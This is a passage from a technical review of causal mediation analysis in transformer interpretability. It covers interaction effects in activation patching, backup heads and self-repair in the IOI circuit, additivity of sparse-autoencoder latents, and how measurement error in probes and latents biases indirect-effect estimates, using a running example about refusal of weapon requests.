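so NIE = PIE + INT, and the total effect is PIE + NDE + INT. None of this requires an assumption about the model. Because researchers usually rank components by noising, the paper concludes that their rankings have included INT all along. It treats the PIE as the effect through the component alone. That is a reasonable description, but the PIE also depends on a background, namely the baseline prompt.

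To find out what makes INT large, let z be the residual stream just after M has written to it, and let Ψ be the map from z to the output. Write z* for the baseline value of z, δ_M for the change that the exposure causes in M's contribution and δ_B for the change it causes in the bypass. The four runs continue from the corners of a parallelogram: z*, z* + δ_M, z* + δ_B and z* + δ_M + δ_B. This gives

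PIE = Ψ(z* + δ_M) − Ψ(z*)

NIE = Ψ(z* + δ_B + δ_M) − Ψ(z* + δ_B)

Both are changes in Ψ along δ_M, at two different places. Their difference measures how much the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as we move along δ_B, which is a second derivative. Integrating over the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the Hessian of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

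|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, as it is for the usual attention, normalisation and GELU or SwiGLU layers. INT is zero if the exposure leaves either M or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ is separable on the parallelogram, meaning that the effects of moving along δ_M and along δ_B add. This includes the case where Ψ is affine there (linear plus a constant).

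The bound is more useful for explanation than for calculation, because we can measure INT exactly with four runs and the greatest curvature is hard to find. It explains why small changes to a prompt produce little interaction. If both displacements shrink to a tenth, INT shrinks to about a hundredth, while the PIE shrinks only to about a tenth. The same algebra applies to W if we keep the same two values of M and replace δ_B with the change that W causes in the bypass. A W that hardly changes the bypass can therefore hardly interact with M.

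### How large the interaction is in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the NIE and PIE of every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, a sentence gives the year an event began, such as 1732, and the first two digits of the year it ended, 17. The model should prefer endings above 32. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model should choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject.

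| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement prompts differ in one word, and the two rankings are almost the same. The rankings have much less in common when all the names change and no name occurs twice. IOI appears with both kinds of baseline, which shows that the choice of prompts matters even for the same model and task. However, a rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many that do almost nothing, so a low value alone does not show that the important heads interact.

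The results for single heads do show this. Wang and colleagues (2023) had identified a circuit of 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small and worked out their roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the baseline in which no name repeats. The outcome is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
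|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover: copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Induction head: helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition head: steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover: favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

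L9H9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads because inserting its output into a run that lacks the correct name has a large effect. Removing that output from the normal run has little effect, so the head ranks only twelfth by NIE. L5H5 is like the aspirin in Pearl's example, which works only together with the drug. Its signal about a repeated name has no effect in a prompt where the other heads have detected no repetition, but removing the signal from the normal run greatly harms performance.

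Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE and between 15 and 128 by NIE. Nine heads that detect the repetition are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, L5H5, is in the top 26 by PIE, at rank 19. The averages also leave out differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than its mean.

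### Groups of components

Adding up single-component effects ignores another kind of interaction, between the components themselves. Let Y_S be the output of the active run when every component in the set S has its baseline value. For two components P and Q, the cross-interaction is

xINT(P, Q) = Y_P + Y_Q − Y_PQ − Y_∅

and the effect of patching both is NIE(P) + NIE(Q) + xINT(P, Q). A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as with a backup. A negative value means that each matters less, as when one component supplies the other's input. For larger groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single NIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A group of K components has 2ᴷ − K − 1 such subsets, which is 1,013 for ten components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

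A researcher can avoid most of these terms by treating groups of heads as single components. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with baseline values lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. But replacing all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, less than replacing the 26 alone. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

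In the greater-than task, ablating (removing or replacing) the second MLP of GPT-2 small, MLP1, lowers the outcome by 0.374, and ablating the third, MLP2, lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891), so scoring the MLPs one at a time understates their combined effect.

A component's INT does not show which other components it interacts with. L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs (−0.503 for L5H5 and 0.630 for L10H7). The signal from L5H5 reaches the output partly through L8H6, while L10H7 does more harm when L8H6 is working.

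Artificial test models tend to lack these effects. Tracr compiles hand-written algorithms into transformer weights, and researchers use the compiled models to check interpretability methods because they already know the right answer. Each variable in such a model has its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was negligible (below 0.00001 for every mediator and pair of inputs) in 99 of 129 compiled programs. A method that passes tests on these models may still fail when components interact.

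### Where the interactions come from

If everything after the mediator were linear, nothing would interact. Four parts of a transformer prevent this.

An attention head computes how much to read from a token by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how high attention scores arise when features in the query and the key align. The effect of a feature in the key therefore depends on the query. The softmax function then makes the weights sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less to others, and the head multiplies these weights by the information it copies.

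**Normalisation.** Before each component reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Anything that changes the length rescales every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the consequence for a head in the last layer. If ablation changes the divisor from S to S′ and the head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit by D, then

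change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

If the original logit is 10, a head's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets about 40% of the loss. When the output of one head in Pythia-160M was replaced with its output from unrelated text, the ratio was above 1 about 91% of the time on the tokens where the head had contributed most.

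**Gating.** MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function to their input, and in many recent models an MLP also multiplies two functions of the residual stream. If a neuron responds only when its input exceeds 1.5, two features that each add 1 have an effect only when both are present. If the threshold were 0, each would also have an effect alone.

Later components sometimes compensate when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit with the fall in the logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. It was partial, varied greatly between tokens and sometimes overshot, so that removing a head improved the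 prediction. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation, and another part to a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the head's output.

If a later layer always cancelled 70% of a head's output, the head's effect would be smaller but would still add to the other effects. Self-repair produces an INT when its strength instead depends on the rest of the prompt, and the variation between tokens suggests that it often does.

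The best-known case of effects that don't add up is the backup heads of the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three name movers changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight documented backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) find that the backups as a group have a higher NIE than the name movers, 0.74 to 0.14, unless later components are kept from compensating.

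Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model by its activations, its gradients or the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. A log of normal runs contains no cases where the name movers fail, so analyzing it could not reveal a completely dormant backup.

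However, the label "backup" covers several behaviours. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers have nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. The effects of other backups do change. The NIE of L10H2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 goes from −0.36 to 0.24. Gong and colleagues remove heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues insert values from another prompt. Rushing and Nanda show that zeroing can strongly change the length of the residual stream vector, which may create some of the apparent repair.

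### The case for additivity

Interactions are strongest when the prompts differ a great deal, and many studies can avoid such prompts. Vig and colleagues changed one word in each sentence and found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. INT is the difference between the total effect and that sum, so it was small, and the bound explains why. A researcher who chooses an exposure that changes little else can expect additivity to hold fairly well.

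Making only a small change to the prompt gives clearer results but covers fewer mechanisms. In the IOI task, swapping the two names makes the NIE and PIE rankings agree but removes all four induction heads from the top 26, because both prompts contain a repetition. Small changes also don't help with a log of real requests, where requests that mention weapons differ from the rest in many ways.

A curved function is nearly straight over short distances, so the effects of small edits may also add, even when the prompts being compared are very different. Edits to late features pass through fewer layers before the output, so less curvature can accumulate and their effects should add more closely. Experiments on SAE latents, described below, support both expectations.

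Another argument is that if features point in nearly orthogonal directions, changing one should leave the others unchanged. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive a bound on how much editing one feature affects others. The bound shrinks as the average squared overlap between directions falls. SAE training did not make the directions nearly orthogonal by itself, so they added a penalty for overlap and then retrained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, around the resulting SAE. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model solved the same problem about Aquaman.

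Near-orthogonality helps an edit change only its target, which matters for any claim about a particular concept, but it does not make effects add. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, the logits are linear in the features, so effects on the logits add however much the feature directions overlap. Orthogonal features canvary in whether their effects add, because two of them interact if a later neuron activates only when both are present. Of the 129 compiled Tracr models, which keep their variables orthogonal, 30 have interactions.

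Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt, rely heavily on linearity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built them for an 18-layer language model. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses sparse features to predict the MLPs' outputs rather than reconstruct its own input. They also froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. With these fixed, each feature's influence on a later feature's input is its own activation times a constant, and the influences add.

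The real model recomputes attention and normalisation after every edit, but a frozen graph holds them fixed. The graph therefore omits the influence of features on where heads attend, as well as any repair through normalisation. L8H6 has the largest INT of the S-inhibition heads and probably works mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so a frozen graph would show the name being copied but not why the model chose it. Even with freezing, the features remain nonlinear, since each switches on only above a threshold. A graph also describes one prompt, while the NIE and PIE compare two, each with its own attention weights. A researcher could test how much freezing matters by measuring INT with attention and normalisation left free, then again with both frozen.

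### Tests on learned features

Most of the evidence so far concerns attention heads, but Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested additivity directly on SAE latents in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed random subsets of them, keeping everything else in the activation fixed, including the SAE's error. They measured the output in logits for 384 subsets, fitted an additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the remaining 128. They quantified non-additivity as the share of the output variance that the additive model fails to predict.

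At the main layers Ma and colleagues studied, all fairly late, this share was between about 0.015 and 0.08 across six tasks. In early layers it was between 0.11 and 0.32. The share did not always fall with depth, and in Llama it rose from 0.20 to 0.26 on a name-copying task. Halving the size of each edit reduced the share in eight of nine settings. Ma and colleagues also replaced the latents with random combinations of the same directions that had the same total. The latents' effects were closer to additive than those of the random combinations in all 18 pairings of model and task, though the margin ranged from almost nothing to more than a factor of five. SAEs therefore seem to find units whose effects add better than those of arbitrary directions.

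These figures are encouraging, but a large interaction can leave only a small share of the variance unexplained. If two latents each raise the output by 1 when the other is absent and by 0.5 when it is present, the additive model misses only 5% of the variance. The problem can be worse with 16 latents. If all had the same average effect and every pair interacted equally, the additive model could still explain 95% of the variance. Yet a latent's effect could be 2.3 times its average when the other 15 were absent and slightly below zero when they were all present. Random subsets nearly always contain about half of the latents, so they rarely test these extremes.

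The experiment also leaves the exposure and the rest of the activation unchanged. It measures interactions among latents but not between a latent and its bypass, so we can't use it to determine whether a latent's NIE equals its PIE.

Ma and colleagues found much larger interactions when they added 16 published steering directions to Llama, each in a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding terms for pairs reduced this to 39%. Some of the difference may come from measuring accuracy, which changes only when the leading answer changes. The edits also affect one another, since a direction added in layer 12 changes the computation in later layers that receive their own edits.

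Other studies of learned features find both positive and negative interactions. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a transcoder feature in Llama-3.2-1B for words that start with J. This feature strengthens the effect of a later feature for given names (a synergy of about 0.156), but overlaps with a feature for the name "Jacob" (about −0.375). *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on single-cell data, removing two features from the same biological pathway together always had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74 over 20 pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that a feature can contribute coherently without pushing the output in the same direction in every context. Additivity thus seems a fair approximation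 for small edits to late latents, but a poor assumption for large edits, early layers or features with overlapping roles.

### A two-by-two test

A researcher cannot test the condition on M and W from logged data alone, but can with access to the model, by patching M to the same two values in prompts with and without W. The factors in this two-by-two design are the mediator, M, and the variable that might change its effect, W. Adding the exposure as a third factor lets the researcher test the conditions on W and on the exposure together. Each template then has four versions, which name a weapon or a harmless object and end with or without "for my novel". The researcher runs each version twice, once with M patched to each value, for eight runs per template. The difference between a version's two outputs is M's effect in that version.

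Suppose that the average effects on the logit of refusal are:

| | No novel | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Harmless object | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Mentioning a novel hardly changes the effect of M, so this W would not stop an analyst from applying the mediation formula to similar logs that did not record mentions of novels. But naming a weapon more than doubles the effect of M, so GENIUS would be unsuitable, and the NIE and PIE would need separate estimates. To get INT itself, the analyst would replace the two fixed values with M(a) and M(a*) from each template.

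The same design works for U. The researcher varies a property of the text before the word where M occurs, such as a hostile tone. Tone would normally change M as well, but patching prevents this, so any change in M's effect must come from the bypass. Testing a shared upstream feature L requires patching L too.

Failing to detect an interaction is not evidence that there is none, especially with few prompts. It is better to decide beforehand how large an interaction would be tolerable and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. In the IOI study, for example, the 95% interval for L9H9's INT was ±0.066 with 1,000 pairs of prompts, which implies about ±0.21 with 100 pairs. The test should also use the scale of the final claim, which means probabilities for a conclusion about refusal rates.

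The results about W and U concern averages, so interactions that cancel across prompts do not invalidate them, as long as the tested prompts have the same mix as the log. If the mix differs, the interactions may not cancel.

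## How measurement error in a feature changes the estimate

The methods for recorded data have so far treated the mediator's value as known. When the mediator is a concept inside a model, such as its recognition of danger, an analyst has only a probe score or an SAE latent. We write M for the true value and R for this reading. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that errors in R threaten the consistency assumption, because two prompts with the same reading can have different values of M, so we cannot tell from the reading which potential outcome we are observing.

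### Classical error and attenuation

Under classical measurement error, the recorded value of a feature is R = M + ε, where M is the true value and ε is an error with mean zero that is independent of M, the exposure, the outcome and any confounders. *The trouble with triples* describes measurement error as variation that does not propagate from cause to effect, so an error in R does not change the outcome.

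To see what this does to the NIE, leave out confounding and suppose that

M = βA + e

Y = τA + θM + noise

where e has the same variance in both exposure groups. The reliability of the reading, given the exposure, is the share of its variance that comes from M:

λ = Var(M | A) / [Var(M | A) + Var(ε)]

The best linear prediction of M from A and R is βA + λ(R − βA). It starts at the group's mean and moves only a fraction λ of the way to the reading. Putting this prediction into the outcome equation gives the regression that the analyst ends up fitting:

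Y = λθR + [τ + (1 − λ)θβ]A + noise

The error doesn't bias the estimate of β, because it has the same mean in both groups. The estimated NIE is therefore λθβ, and the remaining (1 − λ)θβ is added to the estimated direct effect. If the true NIE is 0.6 and the true direct effect is 0.4, a reliability (λ) of 0.5 changes the estimates to 0.3 and 0.7, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that most of the effect does not pass through the feature.

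Reliability is lower within exposure groups than across all prompts. Suppose the exposure is balanced and raises M by 4, while M and the error each have a variance of 1 within a group. The difference between the groups adds 4 to the variance of M across all prompts, so reliability is 5/6 overall but only 1/2 within a group. An estimate that uses a probe can therefore miss half of the indirect effect even if the probe separates weapon requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

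Neither more data nor a more flexible model of the outcome reduces the bias from measurement error in a feature. Ting (*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, 2026) trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples of the line y = 2x with noise added to x. Its predictions shrank towards the mean by the same factor as those of ordinary regression. The factor was about 0.9 when the noise had a third of the standard deviation of x, 0.5 when the two were equal and 0.1 when the noise was about three times as large. Penalising large weights made no difference. Noise in the outcome, such as random mistakes by a grader, adds scatter but does not bias the slope.

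### Why GENIUS survives classical error

If an unmeasured variable U also confounds the mediator and the outcome, confounding and measurement error both bias the regression estimate. GENIUS, which recovers θ from the way the exposure changes the mediator's variance, can remove both biases. Fulcher and colleagues prove that it identifies the NIE under classical error, even when U and W are both present.

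Within an exposure group, the covariance of R and Y equals the covariance of M and Y, because ε is unrelated to Y. The variance of R exceeds the variance of M by Var(ε), which is the same in both groups. The subtraction between groups that removes the confounding therefore also removes Var(ε).

In the earlier worked example, M = A + U + e and the true NIE is 1. The exposure raises the variance of M from 2 to 3.25 and its covariance with Y from 1 to 2.25. Measurement error with a variance of 1 in both groups raises the variances to 3 and 4.25. Their difference is still 1.25, so GENIUS returns 1.25/1.25 = 1. Regression gives (1 + 2.25)/(3 + 4.25), or about 0.45, compared with 0.62 when M is known exactly.

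Fulcher and colleagues added this error to their simulation. Regression had a bias of −55.1%, in line with the calculation, and none of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. GENIUS had a bias of 5.4%, and 94.3% of its intervals contained the true value. The remaining bias probably comes from the sample size, because GENIUS divides by an estimated difference in variance. The true difference is 1.25, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.33 in samples of 1,000 units. The measurement error also raised the variance of the GENIUS estimate from 0.036 to 0.091.

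### Errors that are not classical

GENIUS requires equal error variance in both exposure groups. If error with a variance of 1 occurs only under exposure, the variance of R is 2 at baseline and 4.25 under exposure. The covariances still differ by 1.25, so GENIUS returns 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. If the same error occurs only at baseline, the variances are 3 and 3.25, and GENIUS returns 1.25/0.25 = 5.

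A change in error variance can also make the method look applicable when it is not. If the variance of M is 2 in both groups and only the error variance changes, the variance of R changes, so a test for changing variance will pass. But the covariances are equal in both groups, so GENIUS returns 0 whatever the true effect is.

A constant scaling error does not change the estimated effect through the feature. If the reading R is always half the true value M, each unit of R corresponds to two units of M, so the estimate of θ doubles, the estimate of β halves, and their product stays the same. A probe score therefore needs no natural unit, as long as its scale is the same for every prompt.

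Missing values are different. Suppose a random 20% of readings are zero whatever M is. The mean of R is then 0.8 times the mean of M, which reduces β from 1 to 0.8. The covariances with Y also shrink by a factor of 0.8, to 0.8 and 1.8, so they differ by 1. The variance of R is

0.8 × Var(M) + 0.8 × 0.2 × (mean of M)²

The mean of M is 0 at baseline and 1 under exposure, so the variances of R are 1.6 and 2.6 + 0.16 = 2.76. GENIUS estimates θ as 1/1.16 = 0.86 and the NIE as 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.69. The 0.16 term grows with the mean of M. If the means were 3 and 4, the same 20% of missing readings would reduce the estimated NIE to 0.38.

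| Reading | NIE from regression | NIE from GENIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.62 | 1 |
| Error variance 1 in both groups | 0.45 | 1 |
| Error variance 1 only under exposure | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Error variance 1 only at baseline | 0.52 | 5 |
| Always half the true value | 0.62 | 1 |
| Zero in a random 20% of cases | 0.48 | 0.69 |

### Probes that respond to something else

A probe has almost none of the physical noise that makes a blood test vary from one sample to the next, because the same prompt always produces the same activations and therefore the same score. Its error comes from other properties of the prompt that also affect the score. Unlike classical measurement error, these properties may respond to the exposure, and the model may use them to produce its output.

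*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary probes with probes built on SAE latents, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. One task was to distinguish human writing from text by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random AI text above a random human one 82% of the time. But the latent mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same task was also most active on punctuation.

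To see what this does to a mediation estimate, let R = M + V, where V is the other property. Suppose the exposure raises M by 1, M and V are unrelated within each exposure group, and both have a variance of 1.

- If M raises the outcome by 1 and V has no effect on it, the true NIE is 1 and the estimated slope is 0.5. The estimated NIE is 0.5 if the exposure leaves V alone, 0 if the exposure lowers V by 1, and 1 if the exposure raises V by 1. In the last case the answer is right by luck.
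- If M has no effect, V raises the outcome by 1 and the exposure raises V by 1, the true NIE is 0. But the slope is still 0.5 and the exposure raises R by 2, so the estimated NIE is 1. The estimate credits M with everything that V does.

Measurement error can therefore push the estimate in either direction. GENIUS only partly solves this problem. If the exposure changes the variance of M but not that of V, GENIUS estimates θ correctly, but β still includes the exposure's effect on V.

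Removing an unwanted property after training does not always help. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network trained on its inputs alone learns their effect plus whatever part of an omitted variable's effect the inputs can predict. For example, if a stricter team of annotators labelled some of a probe's training texts, and those texts were in a different style, the probe will learn partly to recognise the style. The paper also shows that regressing the omitted variable out of the predictions after training generally leaves some of this bias, whereas including the variable as a control when fitting the last layer can remove it. Both methods require the analyst to know about the variable and have a record of it.

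### Latents that miss their concept

People usually name an SAE latent after looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see relevant texts that fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents activate on relevant texts. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts and calculated the fraction that activated the latent. This fraction averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma 2 2B SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

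Poor imitations do not seem to explain the misses. In a blind check, human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. Even among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the similar texts. These averages cover only fairly common latents that still responded to shortened examples. These criteria excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

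Even a modest miss rate can cause a large error in the estimate. In the earlier refusal example, the feature is on for 80% of weapon requests and 30% of others. Among weapon requests, the refusal rate is 0.9 with the feature on and 0.5 with it off, so the NIE is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Suppose the latent misses the feature at random 15% of the time and never gives a false alarm.

1. The latent is active on 68% of weapon requests and 25.5% of others, a difference of 0.425 instead of 0.5.
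2. It is silent on 32% of weapon requests. In 20 of those 32 points the feature is really off, but in 12 it is on.
3. The refusal rate when the latent is silent is therefore (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.9)/0.32 = 0.65, so the latent appears to raise refusals by only 0.25.
4. The estimated NIE is 0.25 × 0.425, or about 0.11.

The estimate falls by almost half because the feature is usually on in weapon requests, so a few misses make up a large part of the small "off" group.

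Misses are often systematic. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a latent for the phrase "living room" that identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase. If the log contains both languages and the model refuses at a different rate in French, the error is related to the outcome. If the exposure changes the language, the error is also related to the exposure. The estimate of β is then too small if misses are more common under exposure, and too large if they are more common at baseline.

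Some misses are caused by absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Tian and colleagues summarise, studied this problem. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra if there is a separate latent for algebra. Sparsity encourages absorption because training favours one active latent over two. In a related problem, splitting, several latents share one concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that because of both problems an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

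Absorption is worse than random misses when the specific case occurs mainly under exposure. Suppose half of the weapon requests that activate the feature in the refusal example are about rifles, and a "rifle" latent absorbs them all. The general latent is then active on only 40% of weapon requests, compared with 30% of harmless ones. Among weapon requests, the refusal rate when the general latent is inactive rises to (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5)/0.60, or 0.77. The estimated NIE is 0.13 × 0.10, or about 0.01 instead of 0.20. An analyst who finds the other latents can treat the whole group as the mediator, which also deals with splitting.

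### Shrinkage and reconstruction error

Many SAEs keep most latents at zero with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' sizes. The penalty also makes the active latents too small. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight numbers and represented 22 of them. Refitting the latents' sizes without the penalty, while keeping the same latents active, raised them by 22.5%. In an SAE that instead keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, the same refitting changed the sizes by only −0.05%.

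Shrinkage that reduces every value by the same percentage does not change the NIE, because the change of scale cancels. But an L1 penalty increases by the same amount for each extra unit of activation, so when the directions do not overlap, it subtracts the same amount from every active latent. Suppose a latent is zero at baseline and averages 2 under exposure, and shrinkage subtracts 0.4 from its exposed values. The slope among exposed prompts is unaffected, but β falls from 2 to 1.6, so the NIE is 20% too small. The error depends on the exposure here because shrinkage lowers the exposed values but leaves the baseline zeros unchanged.

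Reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the SAE leaves out. SAE training minimises the squared error, so across the training text the error is roughly uncorrelated with the latents, like the residual of a regression. If this also holds for one feature within each exposure group, the feature's true value is M = R + r, where r is uncorrelated with the reading R. This is called Berkson error, and it does not attenuate the slope in a linear model, because a one-unit difference in R corresponds to an average difference of one unit in M.

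The remainder r is part of the model's computation, so it can respond to the exposure and later layers can use it. If the exposure raises M by 1, of which 0.7 appears in the latent and 0.3 in the remainder, and θ is 1, the estimated NIE is 0.7 and the other 0.3 is counted as direct effect. If the remainder moves in the opposite direction to the latent, the estimated NIE is too large. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe sparse feature circuits, a method that keeps the reconstruction error as a separate node in the causal graph. An analyst can do the same in a mediation study by treating the error as a further mediator, although the error has no clear meaning.

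### Dictionaries that disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same model may not contain the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens' worth of activations, with the architecture and number of training steps held fixed. They then paired the latents of each smaller-data SAE with those of the 500-million-token one. A pair counted as a strict match if both the encoder and the decoder directions selected it and had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of strict matches was:

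| Training data | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million tokens | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the largest, so good reconstruction does not show that a latent is reproducible. In one pair of moderately similar latents, the one from the smaller SAE responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

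Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the random starting point. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points also learn substantially different features. They also cite a milder result from Gerasimov and colleagues, who report that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and fall within groups of directions that do reappear.

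Measurement error in a feature is only partly a problem of noise. Each latent's activation can be measured exactly, but it is uncertain which latent, if any, corresponds to the concept. The difference between two candidate latents' activations depends on the content of the prompt, so it can be related to both exposure and outcome and can raise or lower the estimate. Repeating the analysis with several dictionaries at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of dictionary.

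### Patching a noisy feature

A researcher with access to the model can edit the activation instead of regressing the output on a reading. Classical error then causes no attenuation. Suppose the researcher moves the activation along a feature's direction by the difference between the feature's readings on the two prompts. Noise makes some edits too large and others too small, but if the feature's effect is linear, these errors average out and the mean effect is θβ, which is 1 in the worked example. Regression gave 0.45.

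Misses still lower the estimate under patching, but by less than they do in the log. If the latent fails to activate on the prompt that should supply the value, patching transfers nothing. In the refusal example, random misses on 15% of requests would give an NIE of about 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.17, assuming that each edit otherwise works fully. The estimate from the log was lower, at 0.11, because the misses also contaminated the comparison between "on" and "off".

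The more serious danger is that the edit changes something other than the intended variable. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with a model that has two internal numbers. The first number is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers do not use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but later layers would add twice its value to the output. A researcher chooses the diagonal direction, halfway between the two. On ordinary prompts, the value along this direction tracks the concept perfectly. Patching along it from a prompt with the concept, (1, 0), into one without, (0, 0), changes the second prompt's numbers to (0.5, 0.5). The output rises by 1, although the concept normally has no effect on it. A regression on recorded activations would have correctly shown no effect here, since the output does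 not vary with the first number.

Conversely, editing along a latent's direction can work even when reading the latent does not. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of features pointed in exactly opposite directions. A latent for one feature in such a pair matches the other almost perfectly if the researcher ignores the sign, but it never responds to that other feature because a latent cannot be negative. Of 22 features with a close match by direction, two had a matching latent that never responded to them in a well-trained SAE, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Recording or ablating such a latent would suggest that the feature does nothing, but pushing the activation along its direction by hand can still change the output. When Bal tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only seven had a close match, and one of the seven matching latents never responded.

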